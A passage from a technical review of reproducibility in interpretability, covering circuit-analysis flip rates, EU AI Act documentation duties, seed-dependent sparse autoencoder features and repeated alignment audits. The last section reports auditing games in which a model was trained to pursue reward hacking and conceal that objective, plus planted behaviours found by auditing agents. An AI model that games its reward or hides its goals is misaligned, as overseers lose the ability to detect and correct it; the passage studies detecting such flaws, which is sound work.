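The metric and threshold determine a circuit's size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. In 8,279 analyses, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 analyses. Comprehensiveness usually means how much worse a model does without the circuit, and only 13 of the 3,960 analyses that used it were eliminated. Sufficiency usually means how well the circuit does alone, and 3,083 of the 3,960 analyses that used it were eliminated. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the remaining analyses, although each metric accounted for a quarter of those planned.

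A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. In the main version, the statement gives the part of the network that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale wrote the rule as ordinary code because a language model might describe the same circuit differently each time.

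### How often the statement changes

The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N is the total number of analyses and n is the number that lead to a given statement, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six place a behaviour in the early layers and four in the late layers. Of the 45 pairs of analysts, 6 × 4 = 24 disagree, so the flip rate is 24/45, or 53%. With a nine-to-one split, it would be 9/45, or 20%. Before the main run, Mahale decided that the statements would count as unstable if the flip rate was above 20%.

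The flip rate across the 7,561 analyses was 73.2%, and the most common statement accounted for 41.1% of them. If nine statements had been equally common, the flip rate would have been about 89%. With other boundaries between size classes, the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%. If all the analyses used the same evaluation metric, it would still be 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice would leave it between 70.1% and 73.1%.

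Fixing the seed gave the smallest reduction, and Mahale concludes that random seeds are not the problem. But sampling noise could still be large. Suppose setting 1 gives "early" with seed 1 and "late" with seed 2, while setting 2 gives the reverse. Changing the seed then changes every statement, but two analyses with the same seed and different settings also always disagree. Comparing analyses that differ only in their seeds would make sampling noise easier to measure.

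The circuits had few edges in common, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04, partly because they differed in size. By Mahale's counts of circuits of each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of the pairs. The index in these pairs could not exceed 0.04, even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one. The low median is therefore weak evidence that the circuits describe different parts of the network.

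### Early layers or late layers

The most common conclusion was "early layers, distributed", in 41.1% of the analyses, followed by "late layers, sparse", in 28.5%. Mahale says these contradict each other because they place the same behaviour in different parts of the network.

The statements come from circuits of very different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. It must be "early layers, distributed", because each of the other two distributed statements came from too few analyses to include all these circuits. The circuits make up 87% of the analyses that led to "early layers, distributed". The sparse circuits are much smaller.

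Both statements could be true of one network. Suppose that 60 components in the early layers each have an effect of 0.1 on the output, and five in the late layers each have an effect of 1. A circuit made of the five strongest components lies entirely in the late layers, while a circuit made of all 65 lies mostly in the early layers. The two analysts agree about the effect of every component and differ only in how many they include. Their statements would conflict only if both were describing the same set, such as the ten most important edges.

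The word "early" may also be uninformative for the largest circuits. Mahale found that random circuits of 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 components of GPT-2 Small, 13 in each of its 12 layers, and always lead to the same statement. If each part of the network covers four layers, these circuits have 52 components in each part, and "early" might reflect only how the rule breaks ties.

Comparing only circuits of the same size reduces the flip rate to 27.5%, a bigger drop than fixing any of the seven choices. Also leaving size out of the statement lowers it to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching sizes have a flip rate of 42.3%, so the circuits the methods found are more consistent than chance. Without the size control, they looked less consistent than random circuits, with a flip rate of 73.2% against 67.7%. Mahale calls that comparison misleading because every large random circuit leads to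 the same statement.

The 27.5% is an average over small and large circuits. Mahale's figures for each size imply that two circuits of the same size lead to different statements about 45% of the time if they have 2,000 edges or fewer, and never if they have 5,000 or more.

Even analysts who find circuits of the same size may have asked different questions. One may have set the removed edges to zero, while another gave them values from corrupted prompts. The edges that matter most in one test may matter less in the other. The analysts' results would contradict each other only if they used the same kind of ablation, the same corrupted prompts and the same circuit size, and still placed the behaviour in different layers.

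### Circuits that barely beat guessing

A circuit that can't do the task is a poor explanation of how the model does it. Mahale reports average accuracies that rise from 0.51 for the smallest circuits to 0.95, where guessing between the two names would give 0.50. The 2,492 smallest circuits, with ten edges each, make up 33% of the total. A few of them could be good, but as a group they barely beat guessing.

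Of the pairs of equal-sized circuits that led to different statements, 87% were pairs of ten-edge circuits. These ten-edge pairs are not evidence that the model has several valid explanations.

Some of these circuits may still support the weaker claim that the model needs their edges to do the task. Removing ten edges could ruin the model's performance even if those edges cannot do the task by themselves. For example, if a signal passes through an early component and then a late one, removing either stops it. The claim that the early component is needed and the claim that the late one is needed are then both true, although neither component is enough by itself.

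Even without the ten-edge circuits, the remaining 2,377 circuits, which have 20 to 2,000 edges, led to different statements in about 46% of same-size pairs. If many of these circuits do the task well, they are the study's best evidence of a real conflict. A reanalysis could set a minimum accuracy in advance and calculate how often same-size pairs of circuits that reach it lead to different statements.

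### Why kappa can be near zero for two accurate circuits

Mahale tested whether the circuits differ in structure but do the same thing, as Makou and colleagues found for circuits that copy words. Mahale recorded whether each circuit was right or wrong on each prompt. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

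The result rules out the strictest version of the objection, because circuits that behaved identically would make the same mistakes and, if they made any, have a kappa of 1. But a kappa near 0 could also have other causes, such as both circuits guessing at random because neither contains a working mechanism.

Two accurate circuits can also have a kappa of 0. This happens, for example, if each is right on 380 of 400 prompts (95%) and they share only one mistake.

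| | Second circuit right | Second circuit wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First circuit right | 361 | 19 |
| First circuit wrong | 19 | 1 |

The circuits agree on 362 of the 400 prompts, or 90.5%. We would expect the same rate if their mistakes were unrelated, because 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0, even though both circuits choose the right name on 361 prompts.

When two circuits are usually right, kappa depends almost entirely on whether they make their few mistakes on the same prompts. Two circuits could contain the same main mechanism but leave out different minor edges, and each might then fail on the few prompts where its missing edges would have changed the result. Their mistakes would be largely unrelated, so kappa would be near 0 even though the circuits work in mostly the same way. In Mahale's data, kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, while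 raw agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.92. A kappa this low can therefore occur whether the circuits mostly fail or mostly succeed.

A high kappa would not prove that two circuits share a mechanism either, because separate pathways can produce the same outputs. A better test would use only the accurate circuits, check whether their shared edges are enough to do the task, and swap activations between prompts, as Makou and colleagues did.

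### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Mahale based the statements on duties in the EU AI Act, which regulates systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in hiring and lending. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of a provider's technical documentation, "as applicable to the relevant AI system". Point 2(b), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. Mahale also cites point 2(e), which covers technical measures that help people interpret the outputs.

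None of these passages mentions circuits. Point 2(b) requires design specifications, which a provider could probably supply without examining the model's internal activations. Unstable circuits would therefore mainly affect a provider that chose to use circuits as evidence.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed providers' duty to produce this documentation from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

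Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the amendment, the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the provider. The article was not postponed, so it applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026, which remains in the consolidated text on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it is unclear how much people can use this right before December 2027.

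### A rule for deciding what to file

Mahale proposes that a company may file a statement if enough defensible analyses lead to it. The company would list the reasonable options for each choice, with a citation for each option, and publish the code that turns circuits into statements. It would then run every combination of options and calculate the share that gives the most common statement. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, at least 90% of the analyses must give that statement.

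Mahale tested two kinds of statement, one for the people who oversee a system and one for those affected by its decisions, each at three levels of detail. None passed, even with a tolerance of 20%. The highest agreement was 72.9%, for the least detailed statement for affected people, which had only two possible answers.

A company that must report every analysis can't run many and file only the most convenient one. The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, but this also means a statement can pass without being true. Random circuits of 1,000 edges all lead to the same statement, so that statement would pass with 100% agreement, although nobody used the model's behaviour to select the circuits. A very vague statement, such as "the behaviour depends on several layers", would also pass easily.

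The result depends on which analyses the company includes. If seven of ten analyses give "early" and three give "late", agreement is 70%, which fails at a tolerance of 20%. If the company adds five slight variations of the analyses that give "early", agreement rises to 12/15, or 80%, and the statement passes. Requiring a citation for every option limits this but does not prevent it, because some methods have many more published variants than others. The company may also be checking its own work. According to the European Union's amending regulation, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III.

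Standardising the settings would make analysts agree, but their shared answer could still be wrong. Two analysts who used the same prompts, ablation, metric and other settings would get the same circuit. Their agreement would confirm that both had followed the instructions and that the software worked, but if an instruction biased the estimate, both would get the same biased result.

A true statement can also fail. If half the analyses of the two-pathway network report that A is enough and half report that B is enough, neither statement reaches 80%, although both are true. The company could instead file the statement that either pathway is enough, but Mahale's rule can't combine the two statements.

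The rule would be more informative if it counted only circuits that pass a stated accuracy test and do better than null models. The company could also group the analyses by the question they answer and report the agreement in each group. High agreement would then show that a claim does not depend on arbitrary settings, and low agreement would point to a real conflict or to several sufficient mechanisms. Mahale's results can't show how often a statement would meet this stricter rule. They cover only one task on GPT-2 Small, and Mahale had not run the planned repetition on another small model, Pythia-160m, when the preprint appeared.

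*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute that counting analyses would not have resolved. Two peer-reviewed papers, one by Chughtai and colleagues and the other by Stander and colleagues, gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn group operations. These are mathematical rules for combining two elements into a third, such as performing one reordering of a list after another. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) brought the two accounts into one framework. According to Lan and colleagues, this showed that both papers were partly correct, but that their different experimental methods made their results incomparable.

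An auditor who had seen only the first two papers would have found 50% agreement between them and rejected both, even though each was partly right. She might equally have accepted both as valid answers and missed the errors in each.

Lan and colleagues want researchers to use a shared platform to keep reviewing results after publication, and to post failed replications and corrections too small for a paper. They also want a record of the experiments and assumptions behind each claim, so that readers are warned if any of these turn out to be wrong. Researchers would use this experience to develop guidelines, such as testing a method on random models and reporting unfavourable cases. Lan and colleagues do not want auditors to treat the guidelines as a definitive checklist, because a study could pass every item and still give a false sense of rigour. The platform does not exist yet, so nobody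 knows whether enough researchers would use it. But a record of assumptions would help with a conflict like the one between early and late layers. Readers could check whether the two analysts had used circuits of the same size before counting how many analysts supported each answer.

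## Sparse autoencoder features that change with the random seed

Two analysts who train SAEs with the same settings but different random seeds can get different features, because the seed determines the initial weights. If a feature appears with one seed but not another, finding it in a single run is poor evidence that the language model uses it.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE's encoder takes the activations at one point in a language model, a list x of n numbers, and calculates how strongly each of m features is active:

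f = σ(Wx + b)

Training sets the weights W and b. The function σ turns most of the strengths in f into 0 and leaves none of them negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each d is a direction, a unit vector of n numbers. The m directions form the dictionary, and c is a constant offset. An SAE for GPT-2 Small might have n = 768 and m = 16,384.

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

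loss = |x − x̂|² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises the SAE for using many features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The usual sparsity term, called L1, is the sum of the feature strengths. TopK SAEs drop the sparsity term and keep only the k largest strengths.

A dictionary with far more directions than the activations have dimensions can reconstruct the same activations in many ways. Requiring sparsity rules out some of these, but the loss still has many local optima, solutions that no small change improves. The starting weights determine which optimum training reaches.

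### Matching the features of two runs

Feature 12 in one run need not correspond to feature 12 in another, so researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the two runs' features one-to-one to maximize their average similarity.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this algorithm once to the decoder's directions and once to the encoder's weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but it is far above chance, because the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given one in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

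Two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained with different random seeds on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features, even though they saw the same text in the same order. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. For TopK SAEs, larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

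Unshared features were harder to describe on average, but some had clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on auto-interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. As the randomised networks showed, such a score is weak evidence that the model uses a feature. But if the feature is real, an analyst who used only the other run would have missed it.

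### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs found a model's true features, the set of features they find should eventually stop changing as the dictionary grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing GPT-2 Small SAEs that had between 768 and 98,304 features and inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others increased the error because the smaller SAE already captured the same information, which the reconstruction then included twice.

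Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use one for each object, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no additional information. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and the second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

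One dictionary may describe an object with separate features for "blue" and "square", and another with a single feature for "blue square". These descriptions are compatible, but matching features by cosine can make them look unrelated. A feature that combines three perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each, so it matches none of them. Dictionary size is a setting, like the width of LIME's neighbourhood, and more data would not remove its effect. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task.

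### Two dictionaries that span the same space

Even dictionaries of the same size can share no features and still cover the same space. Suppose activations have three dimensions, and the first dictionary contains the three axes:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

The second contains

(−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3

Each dictionary consists of three perpendicular directions, so either can rebuild any activation exactly if negative strengths are allowed. But the cosine between a direction in one dictionary and a direction in the other is always 2/3 or −1/3. No pair reaches 0.7, so an analyst would report that the dictionaries share nothing. In 64 dimensions, two sets of 64 perpendicular directions span the same space even if every cosine between them is only 0.125 or −0.125.

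The two dictionaries are equally good answers to which space the activations occupy, but they may differ in sparsity. Suppose the axes stand for "blue", "square" and "large", and an object is only blue, which gives the activation (1, 0, 0). The first dictionary needs one feature, with a strength of 1. The second needs all three, with strengths of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. An ordinary SAE cannot use the negative strength, so its best reconstruction with the second dictionary is about (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), with a squared error of 1/9. If most objects have only one of the three properties, the first dictionary is clearly better. If the activations are spread evenly in every direction, the two dictionaries are equally good.

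The labels also differ. The first direction in the second dictionary would get a label such as "large and square but not blue". A reader would therefore reach different conclusions from the two dictionaries about which properties the network represents separately, even though both describe the same space.

### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. This reappearance rate averaged about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

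The average is higher than the overlap Paulo and Belrose found, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only the decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. Stability also varied widely between settings. The unstable share was 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B, but 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M with 65,536 features.

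Finite training data cannot account for all of the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, whereas estimation error would have kept shrinking.

They then set groups of features to zero and measured the effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Although the unstable group was therefore active more often in total (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%), removing it did much less damage than removing the stable group.

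The unstable features therefore matter little on average. Some of them could still matter a great deal in rare contexts, because a feature active on 0.18% of tokens could determine the output on those tokens with little effect on the overall average. This seems unlikely for most of the unstable features with good descriptions. Their descriptions often concerned spelling, such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

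### Comparing the shared subspace with a random one

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are often different sets of directions within the same subspace, as in the three-axis example. They used effective rank, which is lower when the directions crowd together, to measure how many dimensions the features occupy. It was 0.59 to 0.65 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (about 450 to 500) for unstable features and about 0.80 for stable ones. The main subspace of the unstable features in one run also fitted the unstable features of other runs well.

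Subspaces this large overlap a lot by chance. If we split a direction of length 1 along 768 perpendicular axes, the squared lengths of the parts add up to 1. A random subspace of r dimensions therefore captures r/768 of the squared length on average. For 500 dimensions that is 65%, so even an overlap of 70% would be little more than chance.

For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the overlap was close to the highest that any subspace of the same size could achieve. They compared against random subspaces only in a synthetic test. The best subspace beats a random one only if the features are concentrated in some directions more than others. The low effective rank suggests that the unstable features are, so the overlap is probably greater than chance, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. Smaller subspaces would make a real overlap easier to detect, since a random subspace of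 77 dimensions captures only 10%.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the unstable features of different runs occupy a similar region, even though the individual directions change. A linear classifier was trained to pick out the unstable features of one run from their directions alone, then applied to another run. Its F1 score was almost the same on both runs, at about 0.7. If one feature in ten is unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.18.

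Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered the plane itself better than chance.

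This test had a right answer because the 20 features had produced the data. The SAEs recovered the plane but mostly failed to recover the features within it, so a reproducible subspace does not make every dictionary for it valid. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows only that this mechanism can produce instability, not that it produces all the instability in real models.

### Making SAEs agree

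The simplest way to get more stable features is to use another type of SAE. The table gives results for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK is trained to reconstruct the activations well at several levels of sparsity at once.

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
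|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

L1 is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations less well. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the last TopK version and has about a third as many unstable features, but it uses more features at a time.

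Another approach is to add a penalty on the SAE's weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Among features that remained in use, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at one sparsity level. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

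The penalty also appeared to make features more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Among features with a valid description, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. All 300 sampled features had a valid description without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If steering had failed for the other 115, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might do as well.

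Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same time. Pooling preserves most of what an SAE does, but it favours features that training finds easily.

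In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) aimed to guarantee that independent runs of an SAE give nearly the same dictionary and the same feature strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. They call such an SAE identifiable. The definition includes feature strengths because two runs can learn the same dictionary but use different features for the same input. For example, suppose both runs learn "blue", "square" and "blue square". For a blue square, one encoder may activate the first two features while the other activates only the third, and both can rebuild the activation exactly.

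They prove that runs will nearly agree if the reconstruction error is low, if features that can be active together are nearly perpendicular, and if the data contain enough different combinations of features. To get closer to these conditions, they make three changes to a TopK SAE. The table shows the results as the changes are added one at a time. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched features, and overlap is the Jaccard index of the features that two runs activate on the same input.

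| SAE | Synthetic data: similarity | Synthetic data: overlap | Pythia-160M: similarity | Pythia-160M: overlap | Pythia-160M: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Penalty on similar features added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Encoder with several steps added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

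The complete method is almost perfectly stable on synthetic data. On Pythia it reconstructs best but is less stable than the ordinary SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower stability to the difficulty of training the method. Another possible cause is that a real language model's activations, unlike the synthetic data, are not sums of a few fixed directions.

### Whether two different dictionaries can both be right

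Nelson and colleagues think that two SAEs that find different mechanisms cannot both be correct. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) expect several valid dictionaries whenever a concept needs more than one dimension. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. An SAE could represent this circle with a few features that together span its plane, or with many features that each cover a short arc. In practice, SAEs tend to produce an untidy mixture of the two.

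Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, and one dictionary covers the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart. If the first points at Monday, the others point close to Wednesday and Saturday. A second dictionary has the same three directions turned by 60 degrees, so they point close to Tuesday, midway between Thursday and Friday, and close to Sunday. No direction in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other. Either dictionary can rebuild any point on the circle using at most two features with no negative strengths, and the two are equally sparse when averaged over the whole circle. Neither has an advantage for an ordinary SAE, unlike in the comparison between the three axes and their rival.

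Bhalla and colleagues base their claim about seeds on this kind of geometry. They also moved activations gradually from one day towards another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the position on the circle. Both dictionaries then support the claim that the model represents the day as a position in this plane, whereas the claim that it has a separate Monday feature comes from the chance outcome of one training run.

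An analyst can test whether the two dictionaries are equally good by moving the activations in different directions within the plane. If the rest of the model responds to all of them, neither dictionary better describes what the model uses, but if it responds only along the line between weekdays and the weekend, a dictionary that contains that direction is the better description. Bhalla and colleagues' argument therefore applies concept by concept and does not account for every feature that fails to reappear. An analyst also can't assume that it holds for the spelling features that dominate the unstable group in GPT-2.

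### Claims about features, subspaces and effects on output

A claim that a model has a particular feature should be based on SAEs trained with more than one seed, and should report how often the feature reappears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error and describing an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features. Reappearance also distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from a randomised one, which auto-interpretability scores do not reliably do.

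Claims that a feature is absent are even weaker. If an SAE finds a feature in a quarter of runs, the probability that five runs all miss it is 0.75^5, or about 24%. An analyst who finds no deception feature in a single dictionary has therefore learned little about whether the model represents deception.

A claim about a subspace can hold even when none of its individual features reappears with a different seed. But the subspace has to do better than random subspaces of the same dimension, and the claim is less specific than one about individual features. For example, knowing the plane in which a model represents the days of the week does not tell us which directions in that plane later layers use.

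The measured effect on output depends on which directions the analyst removes. In the three-axis example, removing "blue" from the activation (1, 0, 0) leaves nothing. Removing the second dictionary's direction (2, −1, 2)/3, which has a strength of 2/3, leaves 5/9 of the activation's squared length. Two analysts who each ablate their dictionary's best match for a concept may therefore report different effects. They will agree if they ablate the whole subspace, since removing all three directions has the same effect with either dictionary.

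Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) claim in *PHYSSAE* that the effects of removing features are more stable than the features themselves. They studied small networks that solve physics equations, where only 1–2% of features had a match above 0.7 across SAE seeds. They report that the region of the solution affected by removing a feature was about equally concentrated from seed to seed. But they tested this across networks trained with different seeds, not across different SAEs on one network. They also quote a spread of under 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in their results table range from 0.11 to 0.33. A direct test would remove each SAE's best feature for the same concept from one network and compare the changes in output.

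Adding a feature's direction to a model's activations has the same effect whether or not another SAE finds that feature. If adding the direction reliably makes the model write about court cases, anyone with the model and the direction can repeat the experiment. But this result doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to represent court cases.

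## Repeated audits of a model with a planted flaw

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers can't check whether an SAE's dictionary is correct. They can check an audit's findings if they train a flaw into the model first. In an auditing game, one team plants the flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which is exploiting errors in the system that scores a model during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the result is consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%.

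Human auditors can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for good statistics is nearly impossible. AI agents can repeat a game as often as researchers like, because every run can start from an identical state.

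### How audit reports conflict

Suppose three auditors examine a chatbot. One reports that it recommends bottled water too often, another that it flatters users, and the third reports finding no flaws. The first two can both be right, since a model can have more than one flaw. The third would contradict them only by claiming that the chatbot has no flaws, and a failed search rarely justifies that claim.

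Two circuits compete if each is offered as the full account of a behaviour, but an auditor usually claims only that a flaw exists. One confirmed finding therefore outweighs any number of audits that missed the flaw. Auditors can confirm the claim about bottled water by starting new conversations and counting how often the model recommends it. One of Anthropic's agents formed the same hypothesis from a model's internal activations and then checked it in a similar way.

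Claims about causes do compete. Suppose two auditors agree that a model recommends bottled water, but one says it learned to give answers that its scoring system rated highly, and the other says its training text contained too many advertisements. Both could be contributing causes, but they can't both be the main one. The first explanation predicts that the model has other habits that the scoring system rated highly, while the second predicts that it also recommends other heavily advertised products.

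*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability methods should identify the same mechanism consistently across runs, because inconsistent findings may be noise. This standard is reasonable for claims about mechanisms, but in an audit it would reject findings of real flaws that most runs miss.

### What ten runs find and what they wrongly report

Suppose an audit reports a certain flaw in 20% of runs on models that have it and in 5% of runs on models that don't. On a flawed model, two runs give different verdicts 32% of the time, and both miss the flaw 64% of the time. Ten independent runs find it at least once with probability

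1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

On a sound model, the probability that at least one of the ten runs reports the flaw is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The table shows what this means for 100 models, ten of which have the flaw. In the last row, the auditors check every report with a direct test that confirms 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones.

| When the auditors report the flaw | Flawed models reported (of 10) | Sound models reported (of 90) | Share of reports that are true |
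|---|---|---|---|
| One run finds it | 2.0 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Any of ten runs finds it | 8.9 | 36.1 | 20% |
| At least two of ten runs find it | 6.2 | 7.8 | 45% |
| Any of ten runs finds it, and the direct test confirms it | 8.0 | 1.8 | 82% |

Pooling ten runs finds most of the flaws but makes each report less trustworthy, so auditors need to confirm every finding separately. Pooling also makes a blank result more informative. The chance that the model has the flaw falls from 10% to 8.6% if one run finds nothing, and to 2% if all ten find nothing.

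Requiring two runs to agree filters out false alarms only if they are random. If a model without the flaw has a harmless habit that resembles it, many runs may report the flaw. An auditor who rereads the transcript that suggested the flaw may also misread it again, so the direct test should use new conversations.

Open-ended audits are also more likely to raise a false alarm, because they look for many flaws at once. If an audit checks for ten flaws, each with an independent 5% false-alarm rate, a single run on a sound model has a 40% chance of reporting at least one.

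### Anthropic's agents, alone and pooled

Anthropic gave the auditing game designed by Marks and colleagues to an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs. In many runs, it fixed on an early hypothesis and did not recover. When another agent collected the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

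If each run independently succeeds 13% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. The 42% success rate also depends on whether the agent that collects the findings recognises the right one, and it may have discarded correct findings. The runs may also have tended to settle on the same wrong hypothesis, in which case adding more would help less than if they were independent. The 13% and 42% rates might both be lower on a new game, because Anthropic used this one to develop the agent as well as to test it.

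A second agent, which probes a model in hundreds of parallel conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours. It works by producing many transcripts that might be worrying, which a person then has to review. A third agent could help confirm a suspected behaviour by building a test from a description of it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures came from a few subtle or rare behaviours, so rebuilding a failed test may not help.

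### Sixteen audits of each model

AuditBench has the best public data on variation between runs. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, made by training each of 14 behaviours into the model in four ways. The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeds if a language model grader judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

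The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool has a helper model write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

One of the models expresses scepticism about AI regulation when users discuss particular laws. The table shows how often the agent found this in one version of the model. Two runs agree if both find the behaviour or both miss it. The last column is calculated from the counts.

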